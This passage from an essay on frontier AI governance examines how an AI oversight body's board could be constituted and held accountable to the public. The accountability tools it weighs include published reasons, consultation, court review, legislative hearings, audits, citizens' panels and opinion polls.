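Even that protection may be less secure than Thomas suggests. In a 2010 Supreme Court case about a non-profit board that oversees company auditors, both sides agreed that the board's members were government officers, because Congress had created the board and the SEC appointed them. Thomas wants Congress to name the AI body's first independent governors or set up a committee to choose them, which would make his board look more like that one than like FINRA. If a court decided that the governors held executive power, the President might gain the right to fire them.

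The board would also depend on the companies to fill its independent seats. Under Thomas's plan, a new independent governor needs majority support from both the industry governors and the independent ones. On a board with seven independent and five industry governors, three governors elected by the developers could block any candidate. The supervisor could veto a candidate but couldn't appoint one. If the two groups couldn't agree on replacements as terms expired, the independent governors could lose their majority, unless governors stayed on until they were replaced.

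Voters would have hardly any influence over such a board, because neither they nor the officials they elect could remove its members. The public could still end the mandate through Congress, which could repeal the statute, but it couldn't remove a member who was lazy or too friendly with a developer without dismantling the whole arrangement. This is a serious fault on the delegation account, and on the basic-power account it is excusable only while the body does its job well.

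Congress could reduce the problem by ending the industry's veto over independent governors and letting the supervisor remove a governor for proven misconduct, as the SEC can at FINRA. But each change would give the government more control and make a court more likely to let the President fire the governors.

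## Answering to the public while in office

An oversight body may work for years between the vote that creates it and any vote to close it. During that time, its officials decide which models to test, which results to worry about and which companies to believe. Elections and the threat of dismissal give them some reason to behave well, but neither requires them to explain a particular decision.

Where an oversight body gets its authority determines who it owes an explanation to. A delegate reports to whoever gave her the mandate, so the inspector in the imaginary country answers to the voters, through her department and the legislature. A developer may object that an order went beyond her mandate, but it has no claim to know how she does the rest of her job. On the basic-power account, an oversight body owes explanations to more people. One that forces a company to obey because of a danger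 must show the company that the danger exists. It also owes an explanation to the people it fails to protect, some of whom may live abroad.

This affects who may complain about the body, read its reports and take it to court:

| | Delegation account | Basic-power account |
|---|---|---|
| Complain | Members of the public that lent the power, usually through their representatives | Anyone the body restrains or fails to protect, including people abroad |
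| See its reports | The legislature in full, and the voters as far as safety allows | Also developers and foreign governments whose people are at risk, as far as each needs them |
| Sue | Anyone to whom it gives an order outside its mandate | Also anyone whom an unnecessary order or a failure to act seriously harms |

Existing law doesn't follow either account consistently. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone may request a federal agency's records, including foreigners who had no part in giving the agency its power, although the agency can withhold classified material and trade secrets. To sue an agency over a decision, a person normally has to show that the decision injured them in particular. The EU's AI Act lets companies that build products on a general-purpose model complain to the AI Office about the model's developer.

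The two accounts also differ in the reasons an official must give. A delegate has to point to her mandate, while an official who relies on necessity has to point to the danger. The June export letter cited regulations but, according to Anthropic, contained almost nothing about the danger.

### The duty to explain

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Seth Lazar asks what people who govern owe to those they govern. He focuses on governments and companies that govern through algorithms, but his argument also applies to inspectors. He argues that power over others must serve good aims, follow proper procedures and be held by someone with the right to use it. An official who proves that her decision was correct has addressed only the first of these conditions. Lazar therefore adds a publicity requirement, under which a reasonably competent citizen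 must be able to find out that officials are following proper procedures and have the authority they claim.

In Lazar's example, a town uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, tells only the people chosen and keeps no record. One of them orders a passer-by to pick up litter that he didn't drop. The town did choose her, but she can't show it, and Lazar thinks the attempt to give her authority has failed. An AI inspector whose powers appeared only in a classified document would be in the same position. Publicity also matters for taking power back, because people can't withdraw an authorisation if they don't know whether it is still in force.

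Lazar thinks that officials owe explanations first to the political community that authorises them, and only then to the people their decisions affect. They must be able to explain any decision if asked, but needn't explain every one. This is a delegation theory, and Lazar rejects the view that competence alone gives anyone a right to rule. Under this theory, foreigners have a weaker claim to an explanation. He points out that an army has to explain itself only to representatives of the people it protects, not to its enemies. But a Canadian hospital that lost access to Fable in June was not an enemy, and the basic-power account better explains why somebody owed it a reason.

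### When officials need discretion

Bank supervisors can read a bank's internal documents, interview its staff and require changes when they see something worrying. Wills proposes similar supervision for AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. A law would forbid companies to train models above a certain computing threshold unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors would start by collecting reports and spreading good safety practices. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a launch, demand changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence. Supervisors might end up as "well-informed spectators to a catastrophic failure" if companies faced no threat of punishment, according to the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*.

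In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills thinks supervision suits a field that changes faster than lawmakers can write rules. He accepts that supervisors may be arbitrary, too deferential to an industry that pays much better, or so strict that they hold back useful inventions. He also accepts that companies may not know how to comply, and that hackers may attack the supervisors to get company secrets. He would therefore allow supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and supervision could achieve it.

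These are good conditions, but a legislature should apply them to each power separately and check them again later. In three years, a test for help with biological weapons might be reliable enough to support a fixed legal limit. Supervisors would then no longer need discretion over that risk, even if they still needed it to judge whether a model was deceiving its users. People who favour licensed auditors or compulsory insurance, for instance, could also dispute Wills's claim that nothing else can work for frontier AI.

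Discretion makes officials harder to hold to account because much of its use leaves no record. A supervisor may phone a developer and say she would be more comfortable if it waited a month. If the developer waits, there is no order for anyone to read or challenge. Supervisors could address this with little effort by logging every request, however informal, and publishing how many they make.

### Published reasons

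Suppose the testing office in the imaginary country has the power to suspend models. It asks 20 chemistry students to plan how to make a nerve agent. Ten have only a library, and one of them produces a workable plan. The other ten also have a new AI model, and six of them produce workable plans, so the office suspends the model.

The office could publish the section of the Act it relied on, the legal limit, the trial results and the name of the official who signed the order. The developer might then point out that luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one in the results about 6 per cent of the time, and ask for a bigger trial. Rivals could test their own models, and voters could ask whether the limit was sensible. The office would withhold the chemical steps that the model supplied, which might fill a single paragraph.

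Secrecy does more damage to accountability when the danger is a jailbreak, because officials can safely tell the public less when even a rough description may help people find it. The need for secrecy can also be an excuse for not explaining decisions. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, complains that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". Officials could publish the criteria for judging a jailbreak without describing any jailbreak.

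The developer needs more detail than the public does in order to repair the model. But if it learns the exact test questions, it may train the model to pass the test without making it safer. The office could describe the fault to the developer in full and withhold some of the questions. Outsiders still couldn't tell whether the public report was a fair summary of the secret one, so somebody independent would have to read both.

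Publishing more doesn't always inform the public. A 300-page test report posted without explanation would satisfy a demand for transparency, but most voters would learn nothing from it. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) proposes a principle of familiarity, under which authorities explain rules in forms people already know how to use. He wants a rulebook in plain language, a log of changes and a short statement of reasons when an important rule changes, always in the same place.

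### Consultation

When an agency publishes a draft rule and invites comments, developers, researchers and members of the public can see what it intends and respond while the rule can still be changed. American courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important objection, so officials may have to consider a good comment even if they dislike it.

Consultation usually favours people with time and money. A frontier developer can send 80 pages of technical argument, while a patients' group may not know that the consultation is open. Unver's *From Technocracy to Democracy* finds a similar imbalance in the technical standards under the EU's AI Act. Industry and technical experts dominate the committees that write them, even though the standards settle questions about acceptable risk that are not purely technical. Civil society groups take part unevenly, often because they lack resources.

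Abiri's principle of integration would have important rules made by bodies that people already accept as entitled to make them, such as a legislature or an agency using formal rule-making. The body that adopts a rule should have to respond to public comments and explain why when it departs from the public's advice. This fits the delegation account well, because people can see who made the rule and whom to ask for a change. It does not help foreigners unless the agency accepts their comments too, which would take little effort.

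An office can consult the public about its threshold, its deadlines and the number of testers it uses, but not about a weakness that nobody has fixed. It also can't wait 60 days for comments while people are using a model to break into hospital computer systems. In that case, it could issue a temporary order and consult before making it permanent.

### Court review

A lawsuit can force an office to produce the evidence it had when it decided, and a judge can cancel the order. This gives an outsider more power over a single decision than any other instrument here. Abiri calls the underlying principle contestation. It requires an easy way to challenge a decision, an impartial second look within a fixed time, a guaranteed right for the reviewer to see the record, and a remedy that repairs the mistake. Philip Pettit's theory of control through contestation supports the same demand. The hearing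 in the FRONTIER Act, before the Commerce Secretary or someone he chooses, would have a deadline but would be less clearly impartial.

Courts are much better at stopping officials than at making them act. A developer can sue if the office suspends its model, but the people put at risk by a wrongly cleared model may not know about the decision, and a court may refuse to hear them if they do. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should normally not review an agency's decision to take no enforcement action. This gives an office that wants to avoid lawsuits a reason to be lenient. The gap is serious on the basic-power account, because failing to protect people is the worst thing such an office can do. A legislature could narrow it by letting people at risk ask a court to make the office explain a clearance, without letting the court decide whether the model was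 safe.

Judges can read classified evidence in private, but the developer may then have to answer evidence it hasn't seen. British courts sometimes appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret material and argues for the excluded party. After seeing the material, she generally can't discuss it with that party. This would work badly if the dispute were about how the model behaves, because the people who could correct her are the developer's engineers. In most such cases, it would be safer to show the evidence to a few of those engineers, since they already know how the model works.

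### Legislative hearings

At hearings, officials disclose things they hadn't planned to publish. The public knows the June letter had no interagency review because the head of the export bureau told a House committee. Legislators can respond by changing the law or the budget, without having to show, as a plaintiff would, that they were injured. They can also ask why an office did nothing, so hearings partly make up for the weakness of courts.

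When information must stay secret, Lazar proposes that officials explain themselves to elected representatives in a secure setting. This keeps the account inside the chain of delegation, but a legislator may be able to do little with a secret briefing. After a briefing on a surveillance programme in 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he couldn't properly evaluate what he had heard, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and couldn't consult his staff. A legislator who learned the results of a nerve agent test would need advice from a chemist with security clearance, and some way to tell voters that something was wrong without saying what. She could, for instance, have the right to announce that she disagreed with the office's assessment.

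### Audit

An audit can show whether the office does what it says it does. It can cover decisions that nobody has complained about, including decisions to clear a model too easily.

Suppose the office cleared 40 models last year and skimped on the tests for eight of them. An auditor picks five of the 40 at random and has a second laboratory repeat the work. The chance that at least one of the five is among the eight is about 69 per cent. If she picks ten, it is about 92 per cent. She needs to publish only how many cases she checked and how many failed, not the test questions. The office can't tell which models she will choose, so it has a reason to test all of them properly.

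An auditor usually can't order anyone to act, so her report is useful only if a legislature, minister or newspaper takes it up. She also needs access to everything the office holds, and every extra copy of that material is another target for the hackers Wills worries about. Letting her work inside the office's secure rooms would reduce that risk. It is harder to find people who understand the tests and don't work for the office or a developer.

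### Citizens' panels

Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes a People's AI Constitution Council to choose the "constitutions" of AI models, the documents that set out what values a model should follow. Developers now write these themselves. The council's 100 members would be picked at random to represent the country and would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would select three constitutions from submissions by developers, research organisations and members of the public who had collected 100,000 signatures. A developer would have to train a model on one of the three only if it wanted federal contracts requiring such a model.

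The council would oversee developers, not the government, but a similar panel could advise a testing office. The panel would show what ordinary people think once they have had time to learn about a subject, which neither elections nor opinion polls do well. It would be most useful on value judgements, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster medical research. Its members could make these judgements without access to secrets, so it doesn't matter much that 100 randomly chosen people would be hard to clear for classified tests. But they couldn't judge whether the office had measured the risk correctly.

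On the delegation account, a panel of citizens chosen by lot has no authority of its own, because voters did not elect its members and cannot vote them out. If the public splits 55 to 45 on a question, a purely random panel of 100 will have a majority for the less popular side about 13 per cent of the time. A legislature would have to give the panel its powers by law and should keep the right to overrule it.

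### Approval without control

In 1969 the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein warned that people in power can invite the public to take part, change nothing, and then say they considered all sides. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) applies her warning to AI companies. Anthropic asked 1,000 Americans to propose rules for Claude and vote on them, and Meta has tried citizens' assemblies. But the companies choose the questions and keep the right to decide which answers are feasible. A public body could do the same. A citizens' panel might even weaken public control if its approval made legislators less willing to question a body that 100 citizens had endorsed.

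Frazier is aware of the danger of what he calls "participation washing", and his council would have real influence because a developer that ignored it could lose government business. But government and industry experts would write the members' training materials. CAISI would vet those materials and analyse the submissions, and it could recall the council to suggest amendments. After three months of learning the subject from these experts and officials, members might struggle to think of an option that none of them had mentioned. The council should at least be able to call its own witnesses.

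Cohen and Suzor think people also need to be able to challenge decisions from outside. This requires groups that can organise and pool their money, institutions with separate powers, and information from outside the organisation they are challenging. For example, a union that can pay its own chemist is harder to placate than a panel that hears only from the office's chemist.

Arnstein's objection seems right about any panel that officials can ignore without consequence. One way to address it is to decide beforehand what happens if the panel votes no. Suppose a panel votes 70 to 30 against the office's risk limit. The law could make the limit lapse after 60 days unless the legislature voted to keep or replace it. If the limit lapsed, a stricter one should take effect, because otherwise a developer would gain from any delay. This would force elected politicians to decide openly while leaving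 the decision with them. If a no vote has no consequence, the office should describe the panel's role as advisory and not claim public consent.

Good procedures are similarly limited in what they can do for a private regulator. Abiri notes that Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, may improve those decisions. But the board doesn't justify Meta having so much power over public speech. People could likewise still ask who chose a standards authority run by three AI developers, even if it held hearings and published its reasons.

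### Whom people trust

Most Americans want outside oversight of AI companies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey published in September, 86 per cent supported making developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and only 24 per cent had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults published in July, 89 per cent wanted companies to publish safety test results, and 80 per cent supported federal power to block a risky system. In the same survey, 43 per cent said regulations drafted by the industry mainly benefit the companies, while 9 per cent said they mainly protect the public.

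People are less sure who should do the job. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) let people pick up to three entities that they most trusted to regulate AI:

| Entity | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
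| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Independent experts came first, but fewer than half of the respondents chose them, even though each could make three choices. The description also omits the details that would make such a body controversial, including who would appoint and pay the experts and whether anyone could dismiss them.

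Trust in government depends partly on who is governing. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports, from a February survey, that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI. Yet Democrats are also keener on regulation. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 people in February and March, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said government had done too little to regulate AI. Many people apparently want more regulation but don't trust the current government to do it well, which is an argument for giving the power to a body that is harder for one party to control.

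Opinion also varies between countries. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each person saw pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war, and chose the one they preferred from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether their purpose was to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could work out how much each one changed people's choices.

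People in the experiment preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points, but governments to firms by only about three. Those in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred governments, those in India and South Africa had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred firms. Overall, people slightly preferred international rules to national ones, but Americans had no clear preference and people in China preferred national rules. The publics of the two countries with the most powerful AI companies therefore seem the least interested in sharing control with people abroad. The experiment didn't offer an independent expert body or ask about testing frontier models, so it can't show how the option Navigator's respondents favoured would have done elsewhere.

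### What makes people accept an unwelcome decision

Agencies often assume that a fair procedure will make people accept decisions they dislike. Zeitlin, van der Duin and colleagues (2023) tested this on pesticide regulation with a representative sample of adults in six EU countries. They asked participants to rate different decision-making procedures, then showed each participant one that he or she had rated highly. They asked whether the participant would accept an EU decision made that way on glyphosate, a common weedkiller, if it went against his or her earlier view. Participants were substantially more willing to accept such a decision when they strongly supported the procedure.

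If this carries over to AI, an office could win some acceptance from developers' customers and from worried citizens by choosing its procedures with the public's help. But pesticides are a familiar subject that people have argued about for decades, and the decision was hypothetical. Someone whose business depended on a suspended model might be less willing to accept a real one.

These studies measure perceived legitimacy. Abiri's three principles are also meant to produce it, since by "legitimacy" he means that the people under a power recognise it as rightful. Perceived legitimacy matters a great deal to a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which can test a model only if the developer agrees. It may also matter to bodies with legal powers, because they depend on staff at AI companies to report problems that inspectors would never find.

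But people can approve of a power that nobody should have. Abiri cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang (2021), who found that people in China thought better of a policy, including censorship of online speech, when it took a proper legal form, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs that officials had treated people fairly raised approval even more. A government could use both to make an unjustified AI order popular. Most people might also resent an order that the government had every right to issue, because they hadn't seen the evidence for it.

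On the delegation account, a poll can't give an official a power or take one away. Two thirds of Americans in a Navigator Research poll wanted more regulation of AI, but this gave the Commerce Secretary no new authority. A poll's question isn't binding, opponents have no campaign in which to argue, and most of the population isn't asked. On the basic-power account, popularity doesn't change whether a model is dangerous. Polls also usually leave out foreigners whom a decision affects.

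Jeremy Waldron would give public opinion more weight, as a way of nominating one of several capable bodies. But the 48 per cent who chose "independent experts" haven't yet nominated a particular body, and they may disagree about which experts they meant.
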